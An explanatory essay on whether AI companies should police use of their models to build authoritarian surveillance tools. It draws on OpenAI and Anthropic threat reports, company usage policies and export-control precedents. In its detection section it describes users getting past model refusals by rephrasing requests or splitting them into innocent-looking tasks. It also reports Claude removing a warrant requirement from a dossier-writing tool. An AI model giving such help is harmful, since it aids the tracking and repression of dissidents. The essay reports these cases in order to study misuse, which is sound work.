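# Should AI companies police use of their models to build authoritarian surveillance tools?

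## What OpenAI found and banned

Since February 2025, OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, has closed the accounts of users, apparently in China, who asked the chatbot for help with surveillance tools. A surveillance tool is software that monitors, tracks or profiles people without their consent, such as a program that scans critics' social media posts. The bans have started an argument about whether AI companies should police this kind of work and how they could do so fairly.

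OpenAI can ban these users because it is a provider, a company that runs an AI model on its own servers and lets others use it. Every request to ChatGPT passes through OpenAI's servers, so the company can see it and compare it with its usage policy (the published rules on what people may not do with the model). Under OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), people who break the rules may lose access. By contrast, anyone can download the files of an open-weight model and run it themselves, and its maker can't see their requests or ban them. Examples include Llama, from the American company Meta, and Qwen and DeepSeek, from the Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek.

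Almost everything the public knows about the bans comes from OpenAI's threat reports, which describe the misuse it found and the accounts it banned. OpenAI issued the first in February 2024, and the reports had covered more than 40 networks by October 2025. They are mostly about scams, hacking and influence operations (covert campaigns to sway opinion, usually through fake accounts or outlets), with a small part on surveillance. OpenAI paraphrases most of the conversations it describes. It also chooses which cases to publish, and it called its October 2025 set a selection, so the published cases are a minimum.

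### Sales pitches and proposals, 2025

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2025) described the first surveillance case. A group of users had ChatGPT write detailed sales pitches for a tool called the "Qianyue Overseas Public Opinion AI Assistant". They said it collected posts and comments from X, Facebook, YouTube, Instagram, Telegram and Reddit, looked for discussion of Chinese politics, especially calls to attend human rights demonstrations, and passed what it found to the Chinese authorities. The users also had ChatGPT proofread claims that such findings had been sent to Chinese embassies and to intelligence agents monitoring protests in the United States, Germany and Britain. OpenAI named the case "Peer Review" because the group promoted and reviewed surveillance tools.

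One account in the group did more than work on pitches. Its user had ChatGPT debug and modify code that appeared to run the monitoring tool. To analyze posts, the code most often specified Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model small enough for a good laptop, running through Ollama, a program for using open-weight models on one's own hardware. OpenAI saw no evidence that the tool ran on its own models, so any model that analyzed protesters' posts for this client was probably another developer's. OpenAI could not see whether, how or where anyone had deployed the code.

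The group's other requests look like the daily work of a research office. The users asked about American think tanks and about politicians in Australia, Cambodia and the United States. They had ChatGPT translate and analyse screenshots of English-language documents, some of which announced protests in Western cities for the rights of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people from north-west China. OpenAI could not tell whether the documents were authentic or how the users got them. The users also had ChatGPT write short comments about the Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that Beijing bans, but OpenAI could not find the comments posted anywhere.

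How alarming this is depends on how much of the sales pitch is true. A vendor has an incentive to tell a security service that embassies already rely on its product, and OpenAI said it could not independently verify the descriptions. The code is better evidence, because debugging it suggests that the software exists, but it does not prove that anyone bought it. Ben Nimmo, the principal investigator on OpenAI's intelligence team, did not know why one user mentioned so many models. "Maybe they wanted to break up their signal," he told reporters, according to Axios' *OpenAI finds new Chinese influence campaigns using its tools*. When a user spreads a project across models from several providers, each provider can see only part of it.

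Eight months later, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) described bans on several users with apparent links to Chinese government entities. One wanted promotional materials and project plans for a social media "probe", supposedly for a government client. The probe would scan X, Facebook, Instagram, Reddit, TikTok and YouTube for what the user called extremist speech, and for ethnic, religious and political content. The user did not run any monitoring through ChatGPT, and OpenAI could not verify that a Chinese government entity had used the tool.

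A second user asked for help with a proposal for a "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model". The system would compare transport bookings with police records and give early warning when people classed as Uyghur-related and high-risk were traveling. The request did not define that class. This is the most disturbing plan in OpenAI's surveillance cases, but it is also among the weakest as evidence. The user asked for a general proposal, not for help building the system, so OpenAI could not say what technology the police might have used or whether such a system exists. OpenAI did not publish ChatGPT's output, so readers cannot tell how much the model added to what the user already had.

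Another user in the October set asked ChatGPT to identify who funded an X account critical of the Chinese government, and a second asked for the names of the organisers of a petition in Mongolia. ChatGPT gave both users publicly available information, which did not include the funding sources or the names. A third asked for daily summaries of news that mattered to China, including on the anniversary of the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre and the Dalai Lama's birthday. OpenAI compared some of this to an ordinary internet search. It also judged that these were individuals using ChatGPT rather than institutions adopting it on a large scale, so the cases are limited evidence about Chinese policing.

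### A police user's status reports, 2026

The February 2026 case is documented in much more detail, but it is less clearly a case of surveillance. It concerns one account, whose user OpenAI linked to Chinese law enforcement. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) lists the case among influence operations, but the work it describes begins with analysing and profiling critics in order to silence them.

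The user mainly used ChatGPT for editing, periodically asking it to polish status reports on what they called "cyber special operations". The reports covered campaigns against critics of the Chinese Communist Party at home and abroad, and referred to more than 100 tactics. Some were petty, such as flooding a conversation with irrelevant posts. In more serious cases, operators posed as US immigration officials to warn a dissident that their public statements broke the law, and forged documents from an American county court to try to get a platform to take content down. Plain-clothes officers put up hostile posters near the homes of a critic's relatives, then photographed them and circulated the pictures as if they were genuine. According to one report, there were 300 operators in the user's province alone, and others mentioned equivalent teams elsewhere.

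All of this comes from what the user wrote, as does the claim that teams in the province had experimented with DeepSeek-R1, Qwen2.5 and the image-recognition model YOLOv8. The reports described regular use of AI to help with monitoring, profiling and translation. Most of that AI seems to have been open-weight models run on local machines.

In mid-October 2025 the user asked ChatGPT to help design a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, a Japanese politician who had criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia and would soon become prime minister. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month the user asked it to edit a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

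OpenAI could check parts of the user's reports against traces left online. Its investigators found that a hashtag from the anti-Takaichi report had appeared in small numbers from late October on X, Blogspot and the art site Pixiv. They found a website that published dissidents' personal details under the unusual name the user had given. They also found that fake obituaries of Jie Lijian, a dissident who was still alive, had spread in the same month that Chinese-language news reports gave. The obituaries are weaker evidence than the hashtag, because Voice of America had reported on them in 2023 and anyone could have known about them. The hashtag was rare and new, and someone outside the campaign would have had little reason to put it in a progress report.

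The effects are less certain than the activity. OpenAI wrote that it could neither prove nor disprove all of the user's claims, including that some dissidents had stopped posting. Officials tend to exaggerate the success of their own work, but this one also recorded that fewer than 150 of more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms had drawn over 300 shares or comments, a weak result that an official would have little reason to invent. The anti-Takaichi videos that OpenAI found had single-digit views. Harassment, such as forging a court document or visiting someone's landlord, can work without an audience.

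The most recent surveillance request appears in OpenAI's next report, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), published in June. The users spent most of their time on comments and cartoons against American tariffs and technology policy, but they also asked ChatGPT to propose a concept for an AI system to monitor public opinion online. The system was to scrape "harmful" information posted by "key persons", keep logs, download videos for large-scale analysis and send out risk notifications. ChatGPT gave a general answer of about 500 words, with advice on storing and managing data but none on collecting it. Any such system needs storage, but an introductory book on databases would cover the same material.

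In the June report, OpenAI also thought that the people behind a separate group of accounts probably worked at a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. The earlier cases, "Peer Review" with its pitches and the "probe" with its supposed government client, look like the same sort of business. Some of the users OpenAI has caught may therefore be contractors looking for a sale, which would make their boasts less reliable, though the demand for such tools would still be real.

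### How OpenAI tied the accounts to China

OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China, so users there have to disguise their location, usually with a virtual private network (VPN), which routes traffic through another country. The company therefore relied on indirect signs. In "Peer Review", the accounts were active during mainland Chinese business hours and their users wrote in Chinese. The volume and variety of the requests suggested that people were typing them, not an automated program. OpenAI also cited unspecified "other findings". In another case, from February 2026, users who claimed to work for a Hong Kong consultancy wrote in the simplified characters of the mainland, although Hong Kong normally uses traditional ones. In June 2026, the users' vocabulary suggested a link to the police, as they asked for risk assessments of protests, petitioning, crowd movements in Shanghai and traffic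 enforcement.

Together these signs are decent evidence that a person was working in mainland China, although Singapore and Malaysia share China's time zone and also use simplified characters. They are much weaker evidence of whom the person worked for, since every ChatGPT user in China needs some way around the block, including students and programmers. The evidence that the users worked for the Chinese state is mainly what they typed about themselves and their clients. OpenAI's wording has varied with the evidence. In February 2025 it said the users "likely originated in China", in October that they were "apparently linked" to government entities, and in June 2026 that it could not establish the operators' precise institutional affiliation. News headlines have tended to omit these qualifications.

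### Is paperwork worth policing?

OpenAI has published about half a dozen surveillance requests, and ChatGPT mostly responded to them by writing, translating, looking things up and fixing code. Providers have fairly settled reasons to ban hackers, whose malware does damage by itself. They also have reasons to ban influence operations, which OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) defines as "deceptive attempts to manipulate public opinion". A proposal for a police database is neither malware nor an influence operation, because it doesn't break into anything and the official who reads it may know who wrote it.

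There is a reasonable argument for leaving such requests alone. Companies everywhere buy software that tracks what people post about their brands, and much of its code would look the same as a surveillance tool's. OpenAI describes a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating a text or modifying code, that may be innocent or abusive depending on context. The user also gained little. The attempts at profiling found only public information, the listening tool appeared to run on Llama, and the campaign against Takaichi went ahead after a refusal. If bans do so little, it is harder to justify the burden that finding these users places on every other user.

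However, state surveillance is largely office work. A system that flags Uyghurs when they book a train starts as a proposal that someone has to write and someone else has to approve, and a better proposal is more likely to be approved. In the worst cases, users stated their purpose outright, so OpenAI did not have to guess it. A human consultant could refuse the same work without first showing that this would stop the project, and it is not obvious why a company selling the same help by subscription should be held to a different standard.

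The disagreement is over whether a provider should judge the task a user requests or the purpose it serves. A provider that judged only the task would allow nearly everything in these cases, including the Uyghur proposal, and that is hard to accept. To judge the purpose, it would have to decide which purposes of which governments are illegitimate, and know enough about its users' work to recognize them.

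## Where the companies draw the line

The main AI providers, OpenAI, Anthropic (which makes Claude) and Google (which makes Gemini), forbid some tasks for any purpose and decide on others based on who is asking and why. Their rules are similar for ordinary users and differ most for police forces.

### Anthropic bans tracking and the building of trackers

Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, in force since 12 November 2026, has the most detailed ban. Users may not target or track people without their consent by monitoring where they go, what they do online, or whom they talk to or associate with. The ban covers both live monitoring and "analysis of previously collected data", such as searching last year's posts or stored train bookings. Users also may not build or improve tools for such surveillance. That rule would cover the "Peer Review" user, who had ChatGPT debug a monitoring tool that seems to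 have run on another company's model.

Other clauses forbid unmasking anonymous critics in order to harass or watch them, scoring people's trustworthiness without their knowledge or consent, picking out content for a government to censor, and suggesting whom the police should investigate or arrest. The surveillance section doesn't mention sales pitches, whereas Anthropic's section on deceptive campaigns explicitly forbids marketing tools for these campaigns or raising money for them. Several of the surveillance cases OpenAI has published involved sales pitches or similar documents. Anthropic presents its lists as examples, so it could still ban someone over a surveillance pitch, but the user would have had less warning.

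Much of this wording is new. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024) banned tracking a person's "physical location, emotional state, or communication" without consent but had no clause about building tools. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump's America* quoted the same phrase from the September 2025 version. The November policy mostly formalized what Anthropic was already enforcing. In June 2026 the company banned an account that was building a commercial platform to spy on people in Iran and the Persian Gulf, according to Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026). By July, Anthropic's help page *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* told users not to have Claude monitor people's online activities without notice or consent.

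The exceptions have changed too. In 2024 Anthropic barred every official police use except data analysis to find missing persons and back-office work such as summarising documents. It dropped that list in September 2025 because users found it confusing, and Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) said the new wording allowed the same uses. The current policy exempts tracking that people have agreed to (fraud checks on a bank account, for instance), aggregated or anonymised analysis, content moderation, authorised security research, journalism, and legal research by police and courts, provided none of it serves a forbidden purpose. It no longer mentions missing persons, who can't consent to a search, so a detective looking for a trafficked child has no clear permission.

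Anthropic can also loosen the rules in a contract with a government customer, to suit that customer's mission and legal powers, if it judges that the contract and the safeguards are enough to limit the harm. Anthropic doesn't specify in the policy which governments qualify. In an early example, it let selected US agencies use Claude for legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis, such as uncovering human trafficking or warning of military moves. It kept its other restrictions, including the one on censorship.

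### OpenAI wants to approve police work first

OpenAI's current rules, which took effect on 20 November 2026, forbid users to gather, monitor or profile people's "private or sensitive information" without authorisation. They also ban some uses outright, including identifying people in public in real time by their biometrics, classifying people by their social behaviour or personal traits, and predicting from a profile alone that someone will commit a crime.

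A ban on monitoring private or sensitive information may not cover most of the tools in OpenAI's published cases, because they read public posts on sites such as X and Facebook. The rule against classifying people probably closes most of this gap, because a program that picks out critics has to classify them. In 2025 Gizmodo pointed out that OpenAI's ban on "unauthorized monitoring" might permit any monitoring that was legal. The new text fixes that ambiguity, since it appears to require authorisation from the person being monitored.

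Police forces and intelligence agencies need OpenAI's review and approval before they use its services for their work. Its tests for approval are in its *Principles for National Security Partnerships*. OpenAI will not support mass domestic surveillance, which it says includes unconstrained monitoring, inferring people's sensitive traits to disadvantage them, and retaliating against people for lawfully exercising their rights. It also will not support a system that automatically decides that someone meets the legal standard for surveillance or arrest.

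Two words in that ban weaken it. "Domestic" limits it to people within a government's own jurisdiction, so it would not cover the "Peer Review" tool's supposed job of watching protests in the United States, Germany and Britain for Beijing. "Lawful" leaves much to the government concerned, since a state that outlaws a protest can say the people it arrests were not exercising a lawful right. OpenAI deals with this mainly by choosing its customers. It expects to work with the United States and its allies, including perhaps some that are not fully democratic. For those, it says it may consider strategic interests but should not decide on that basis alone, and will also weigh democratic government, oversight and respect for rights.

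OpenAI compares its future decisions to common law, in which each case guides the next. Courts publish their judgments, but OpenAI promises only to share its precedents "with the company", so outsiders will have trouble telling whether it treats two similar police forces alike.

### Google dropped its surveillance pledge

In 2018, before ChatGPT or Claude existed, Google published AI principles that named four kinds of AI it would not design or deploy: technologies likely to cause overall harm, weapons, technologies "for surveillance violating internationally accepted norms", and technologies whose purpose contravenes human rights and international law. On 4 February 2025, it replaced the principles with a version that has no such list.

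Google's *Responsible AI*, the post that announced the change, gave several reasons for it. AI had grown from a research niche into a general-purpose technology. The G7, the International Organization for Standardization and several democracies had published frameworks that companies could follow. The post also cited a global competition for AI leadership, arguing that "democracies should lead" and that like-minded companies and governments should build AI that supports national security. Fortune (2025) identified the writers as Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president.

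These are decent reasons for working with democratic governments on security. They don't explain why Google needed to withdraw a promise against surveillance that breaks international norms, unless it expected its partners to want such surveillance or thought the phrase too vague to apply. The phrase was vague, since governments disagree about what the norms are, but Google could have defined it. The office of Senator Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked the company to explain the removal in writing and say whether it was developing any products for such surveillance.

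Google's *AI Principles* still promise human oversight and due diligence in line with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights". *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2025) called this reference "almost meaningless". That is a little harsh, because the promise of due diligence at least gives critics something to hold Google to. But the current text replaces the 2018 ban on a category of product with a process that lists human rights alongside "user goals".

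The pledge governed what Google itself would build. Its customers are covered by Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), which Google had last changed two months before it dropped the pledge. The policy forbids generating content that "tracks or monitors people without their consent". This wording fits software poorly, since a script tracks nobody until someone runs it. Google also bans using personal data without legally required consent and generating content that facilitates illegal activity, but a state security service can often cite a law that permits what it does. The policy has no separate rule for police. Google may make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, or where substantial public benefits outweigh the harm.

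### Two requests, three answers

The Uyghur travel-warning proposal would have compared transport bookings with police records. In a second, hypothetical case, the police in an American city want a program that reads public posts about coming protests, estimates crowd sizes and lists the accounts organising them.

All three companies' rules prohibit the Uyghur system. Anthropic's policy bans it both as tracking people's movements through stored data and as predictive policing. OpenAI requires its approval for police work, and its principles would not let it approve a system that singles out an ethnic group for the state's attention. Google bans tracking people without their consent, which the system does. The actual request was only for a general proposal, and the rules are less clear about that. Anthropic forbids building or improving surveillance tools and Google forbids content that tracks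 people, but it is arguable whether a planning document does either. OpenAI's approval rule applies most clearly, because it covers work with a law enforcement purpose, which a proposal for a police system has.

The companies' answers differ on the American request. Anthropic would probably allow the crowd estimate, which is aggregated analysis, but forbid the list of organisers, because compiling it means monitoring named people's online activities and associations without their consent. The city could get the list only through a tailored contract. OpenAI would want to review the whole request. It might approve a tool for planning road closures and refuse one for finding people to punish, even if the code were identical. Google's ban, as written, covers the list of organisers, but the police could argue that public safety outweighs the harm, and Google would decide whether it does.

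So each company has kept some discretion to say yes to a government, and none has promised to publish how it uses it.

### A narrow rule or a broad one

A narrower rule would remove some of this discretion. A provider could forbid cyberattacks and influence operations and leave monitoring software to the law. Such software has many lawful buyers, and a provider has to read more of its users' conversations and judge their governments to tell which buyers are lawful. According to Gizmodo, a Trump administration official objected to that kind of judgment, complaining to the news site Semafor that Anthropic was moralising about police methods.

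But when a user states the purpose, as in the title of the Uyghur proposal, a narrow rule would require the provider to help anyway. It would also miss cases with larger consequences than any OpenAI has published. Axios described a consultant to Mali's national security authorities who used Claude to build a system that draws data from the country's mobile operators and compiles dossiers on people. That account includes no hacking or influence operations, so a rule limited to those would have let the work continue.

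Supporters of a broad rule can also argue that AI makes repression cheaper. States have always been limited by how many people they could pay to read files. Anthropic found that a religious affairs intelligence office in China had gone from many teams of analysts to a single office producing thousands of investigations a month with an AI assistant. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Axios that AI makes surveillance cheaper and more efficient rather than changing whom governments target. That alone is harmful, because people whom the police never had time to investigate are less safe once a machine can do it for a few dollars.

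The best reply is that a refusal may not raise the cost again. Mali's government ended up running its platform locally on other models. A broad rule also harms some people, such as missing children, whom Anthropic's current exceptions don't cover, and it gives a private company a say in which governments may watch whom. These drawbacks matter more when the provider is guessing at the user's purpose than when the user has stated it.

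### What earlier exporters had to know

Sellers of surveillance equipment faced this question before AI providers did. In December 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which about forty states coordinate controls on arms and dual-use goods (goods with both civilian and military uses), added equipment and software for creating or controlling "intrusion software", which gets past a device's defences. It also added systems that monitor internet traffic on the scale of a national carrier, search it by personal details such as names and map people's relationships. Sellers had to know what their products could do, and governments decided whether to license the exports.

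The hacking controls caused more controversy. Security researchers complained that the definition covered tools and information they exchanged to repair flaws, and in 2017 the member states exempted vulnerability reporting and responses to attacks. This is awkward for supporters of a narrow rule, who treat cyberattacks as the easy category, because attackers and defenders use much of the same code. That overlap is why Anthropic allows security testing with the system owner's permission. From the start, the network-monitoring entry exempted systems designed for marketing or for managing network quality. Governments evidently thought they could distinguish some brand monitoring from state surveillance, at least when the product was a specialised machine.

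The European Union went further in its 2021 regulation on dual-use exports. An exporter of "cyber-surveillance items" that are not on the usual control list needs a licence if its government informs it that the goods may be meant for internal repression or serious violations of human rights. The exporter must also run its own checks and, if they make it aware of such a purpose, tell the authorities, who then decide whether to require a licence. The regulation covers goods specially designed for covert surveillance, so a general-purpose chatbot would probably fall outside it.

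American courts have considered what a seller must know before it shares liability for a customer's abuses. In 2011 practitioners of Falun Gong sued Cisco, a maker of network equipment, alleging that it had customised technology for China's Golden Shield surveillance system and so helped the authorities to find and torture them. Cisco denied this. In 2023 a federal appeals court let the main claims proceed. It held that the plaintiffs had to show that Cisco knew its help would assist the abuses, but not that Cisco wanted them to happen. The Supreme Court took the case in January 2026 on a different question, whether federal law lets people sue for aiding and abetting at all. The appeals court's distinction is still useful for AI providers, because wanting only the sale doesn't excuse a company that knows its work will assist abuses.

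Sandvine, a Canadian maker of equipment that inspects and filters internet traffic, eventually adopted a cruder test, based on whether the customer's country is a democracy. The US government put the company on a trade blacklist in February 2024 for supplying technology that Egypt used for mass web monitoring and censorship. That September, Sandvine said it would withdraw from non-democratic countries. It had already left 32 and was leaving another 24, and the US government took it off the list in October. This test is easy to apply because the company doesn't have to investigate how each customer will use its products. But it also cuts off every harmless customer in the excluded countries and doesn't prevent abuses by elected governments.

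Exporters rely on know-your-customer checks, in which the seller checks who the buyer is and what the product will be used for. Cisco and Sandvine could ask because they were selling expensive equipment, often to large institutions. OpenAI has had to infer its users' location from their working hours and vocabulary. But an AI provider sees requests as they arrive, while an equipment maker may see little of what happens after delivery. AI providers are therefore much better placed to judge the work than the customer. That favours a broad rule against surveillance tools, enforced where the user has stated the purpose or the work makes it plain. The precedents give much less support to guessing the motives of everyone who asks for help with a scraper.

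### What companies owe

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, also support a broad rule. They are not legally binding, but they ask companies to avoid causing or contributing to abuses through their own activities, and to try to prevent abuses directly linked to their products through business relationships, even if the companies did not contribute to them. Debugging a tool for tracking dissidents looks like a contribution. The principles apply whether or not the state concerned meets its own obligations, so local legality is not a complete defence. Companies are expected to look for likely harms, act on what they find and tell people what they have done, but not to foresee everything.

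Rights groups have applied the same reasoning to AI. In 2018 Amnesty International and the digital rights group Access Now launched the Toronto Declaration on machine learning, which Human Rights Watch endorsed. The Toronto Declaration calls on companies not to deploy a system if the risk of rights violations is too high or impossible to reduce. In 2020 Amnesty reported that companies in France, Sweden and the Netherlands had sold surveillance technology to buyers in China, including public security bodies. Amnesty blamed weak EU export rules.

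These groups want companies to police themselves but don't trust them to do it alone. When Google dropped its pledge, Human Rights Watch argued that voluntary guidelines were no substitute for enforceable law. The change is good evidence for that view, because Google needed no one's permission to withdraw a promise that had stood for almost seven years.

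## Finding the users, and what a ban achieves

Providers handle too many conversations for their staff to read, so they first use software to look for forbidden work, and staff then review what it finds. Anthropic and Google use classifiers, programs trained to recognise particular kinds of request. Google also builds protections into Gemini and disables malicious accounts.

### From a flag to a ban

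Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes this work through cases from December 2025 to August 2026. Some began with a classifier. In May 2026, one blocked a request for help with a grant application for work to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Staff investigated the sender and found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Other cases began with a tip. All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group, led Anthropic to a propagandist in the Central African Republic. OpenAI's warning about a repeat offender on its platform led Anthropic to a covert political campaign in Kenya.

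Investigators then try to identify the user and find other accounts run by the same people. Two groups of accounts linked to Chinese security offices used the same VPN exit point. Iranian propagandists hid their location with VPNs and foreign phone numbers, but named their institutions in conversation and had Claude write documents with official footers.

Anthropic tries to ban every account it can link to an operation. This makes it harder for the people behind it to continue under a spare login, but it also affects accounts used only for harmless work. Of nine accounts tied to a Russian team designing attack drones, eight had done only ordinary freelance jobs. After a ban, Anthropic trains its detectors on the case and may share web domains, account names and other traces with other companies or governments. For example, it told government authorities about an Iranian user who was tracking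 US warships.

The model's own refusals are a separate defence, but users can get around them. Claude refused to write a weekly "stability maintenance" report (the Chinese state's term for suppressing unrest) for one user. When the user rephrased the request, Claude produced guidance that named ten private citizens for "control", which included coercive interviews and close monitoring. Claude also refused Iranian users' explicit requests for profiling, but often built the software they wanted to use for it. It refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from another Iranian user, who then had more success by splitting the work into small, innocent-looking tasks. A provider that judged each request separately would miss much of this misuse.

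### What Anthropic and Google have caught

Surveillance accounts for ten of the 44 cases in Anthropic's report, more than any other category. The rest are nine influence operations, seven Chinese AI labs that copied Claude's abilities, six hacking cases, six conventional weapons cases, five biology cases and one fraud case. Four of the surveillance cases come from China, four from Iran and one from Mali. The last involves S2T, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean surveillance company. Three of the Iranian cases also involve malware or military reconnaissance.

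These users got more help from Claude than users in OpenAI's published cases appear to have got from ChatGPT. One China-based user gave Claude messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups to find people who might inform on Uyghur fighters in Syria, singling out those with relatives still in Xinjiang. Claude then drafted messages to them in Syrian Arabic, which the user couldn't speak, and translated the replies. An Iranian unit used Claude to build a Firefox extension that posed as a prayer-times tool and collected people's identities from social networks. The Malian consultant's platform covered about 25 million SIM cards, and Claude removed the warrant requirement from the part that writes dossiers at the consultant's request.

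Anthropic saw code and data in these cases, which is better evidence than a sales pitch. But it chose them as its most notable and novel cases, so they don't show how common surveillance work is. Anthropic has reported banning a total of 832 accounts for hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, but in September it gave no comparable total for surveillance.

Google's reports are mainly about hacking. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) concentrated on malware that uses AI while it runs, and the 2026 *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* led with attackers' use of autonomous teams of AI agents. The activity closest to surveillance is hackers' research on their victims. Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds* described a North Korean group that used Gemini to profile high-value targets. The group did this to plan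 attacks on them, so a rule against hacking would cover the case without any rule on surveillance tools.

### Searching a billion accounts

People who build surveillance tools are rare among a provider's users, so they are hard to find even with a very good filter. Suppose a provider has 1 billion users, of whom 1,000 are building surveillance tools, and its filter catches 99% of the builders and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It would correctly flag 990 people and wrongly flag about 1,000,000, so roughly one flag in a thousand would be right. At five minutes per flag, reviewing them all would take about 83,000 hours, or a year's work for some 40 people.

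So the provider adds a second check, which keeps 90% of the true flags and 0.1% of the false ones. That leaves 891 builders and about 1,000 innocent users flagged. Nearly half of the flags are now correct, and a small team can review them all. The provider has missed 109 builders, ten at the first stage and 99 at the second.

This result depends on the second check making different mistakes from the first. If both flag a marketing firm's scraper as a police tool, many more false flags will remain. The result also depends on the number of builders. With 100 instead of 1,000, the same checks would leave 89 builders and still about 1,000 innocent people flagged, so more than nine flags in ten would be wrong.

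Filtering flagged users by language or location can miss many builders and still leave many innocent people under review, even though the surveillance users OpenAI has banned were apparently in China. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 600 of the 990 flagged builders write in Chinese, as do 5% of the million users flagged by mistake. Keeping only the Chinese-language flags leaves 600 builders and 50,000 innocent people. The provider then reviews a student in Taipei with a scraping project but not the 390 builders who write in French, Persian or English. Everyone it bans writes in Chinese, so language looks like an even better clue the next time.

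Six of Anthropic's ten surveillance cases had no apparent link to China, so this kind of check would have missed them. Searching by institution can also turn up a lot of innocent work. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with institutions of adversarial states, most of the about 35 research efforts it found were ordinary civilian science.

The tasks users give a model are a better guide than signs of their location. Users in Anthropic's Chinese cases uploaded other people's messages in bulk, filled in templates with a space for each target's exploitable weaknesses, and told Claude to act as an analyst serving the state. A reviewer can recognise these signs in any language. OpenAI's published clues, such as working hours and simplified characters, are easier to defend as evidence of a user's location than as a reason to read the conversation.

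A separate rule does depend on location. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers its service in China. When Anthropic sees signs that an account is operating from China, Russia or Iran, it can require proof of identity, and it bans users who don't provide it. Anthropic can do this without judging what the user is writing. But the rule also shuts out Iranian dissidents on VPNs, who have good reason not to hand over a passport.

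### Who reads the conversations

A provider has to examine private conversations to find any of these users, and critics can fairly call that the kind of surveillance Anthropic's own policy forbids. Anthropic can answer that users consent when they accept its terms, but few people read those terms.

Software does most of the reading, but investigators can learn a great deal about the users it flags. In one hacking case, Anthropic's staff worked out that two users were undergraduates at a university in Hunan, and that one had interned at a security company and was interviewing for a job at another.

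Anthropic found that the Chinese labs DeepSeek and Moonshot had secretly forwarded their customers' requests to Claude, so Anthropic could read messages from people who didn't know it could see them. Some came from engineers building a case-management system for a Chinese city's police, with a tool that compared people's movements with police records. Another came from a user, probably linked to the Chinese military, who asked whether a person followed on CCTV was behaving abnormally. Anthropic learned something important about police surveillance from the forwarded requests, but they also contained company secrets and working passwords.

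How long a provider keeps conversations matters because courts, police and hackers may obtain what it stores. Terms Anthropic published in 2025 allowed it to keep rule-breaking conversations for up to two years and its classifiers' scores for up to seven. OpenAI normally erased deleted chats within 30 days, but in May 2025 a US court ordered it to preserve them in a copyright suit brought by the New York Times, and the order stood for months.

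Companies also have different thresholds for telling the police. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it might refer users to the police if its reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. A contractor's proposal for a monitoring system would rarely meet that test. Anthropic shares intelligence with authorities "where appropriate", so users have little idea of when it will do so.

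Privacy groups made a broader argument in 2021, when Apple planned to check photos on iPhones for images of child abuse before uploading them to its cloud storage. More than 90 organisations asked it to stop, warning that once the system existed, governments would press Apple to look for other images too. Apple dropped the plan in 2022. A chatbot provider has to process each message to answer it, whereas Apple would have searched files on the customer's own phone. But the worry about governments still applies to chatbots, because a classifier that can recognise a plan to monitor dissidents could, with some retraining, recognise dissidents.

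Anthropic's best reply is that dangerous projects often look harmless one message at a time, so someone has to be able to see the whole account. The operators of the chikungunya platform avoided this by sending scientists' requests through a service with zero data retention, which keeps no copy of conversations, and the scientists kept using Claude that way after the bans. Anthropic concluded that it needs to retain some data to offer advanced biology safely. The case for retaining data is weaker for surveillance tools, because a user who escapes detection may do serious harm but won't start a pandemic.

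Providers can limit how much user content they read. They can look at payment cards, proxies and sign-up patterns, which reveal fake accounts but not what the accounts are for. Microsoft investigated a government customer without reading its content. In 2024 Anthropic described Clio, a system that has Claude summarise conversations and group similar ones, leaving out groups too small to protect individuals' privacy. Staff can then spot a template used across many accounts, though a lone consultant's conversations might never form a large enough group. Tips from journalists and other companies narrow the search further by letting the provider start with a single account.

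For surveillance tools, a reasonable compromise would be for the provider to scan conversations with software, keep only what the software flags, and have a person read a user's messages only after a tip or a second, independent check. Some builders would escape, as 109 did in the invented example, but to catch more of them the provider would have to read far more of what innocent people write.

### Where a banned user can go

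The loss of privacy would be easier to justify if bans reliably stopped the work, but there is little evidence that they do. Mali's locally run platform survived the ban on the consultant who built it. The operator of the chikungunya platform returned within days and was using consumer subscriptions under new identities within weeks. In Bangladesh, one person producing fake news rotated through 29 Claude accounts.

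Users can also switch to an open-weight model. Many of these models have licences that forbid abuse, but the maker can't check what happens on a private machine. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built a tool on Meta's Llama. Meta said this broke its terms, but it had little means of enforcing them on a model anyone could download. A licence has more force against a company that hosts the model for others, because that company could lose its reputation and customers.

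Users who leave for open-weight models give up less capability than they once did. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, checked how much earlier a public proprietary model had first reached each open-weight model's score on an index designed for comparing models over time. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was at a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group, used a different index and found an average lag of four months since January 2026. These figures may understate the lag. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones.

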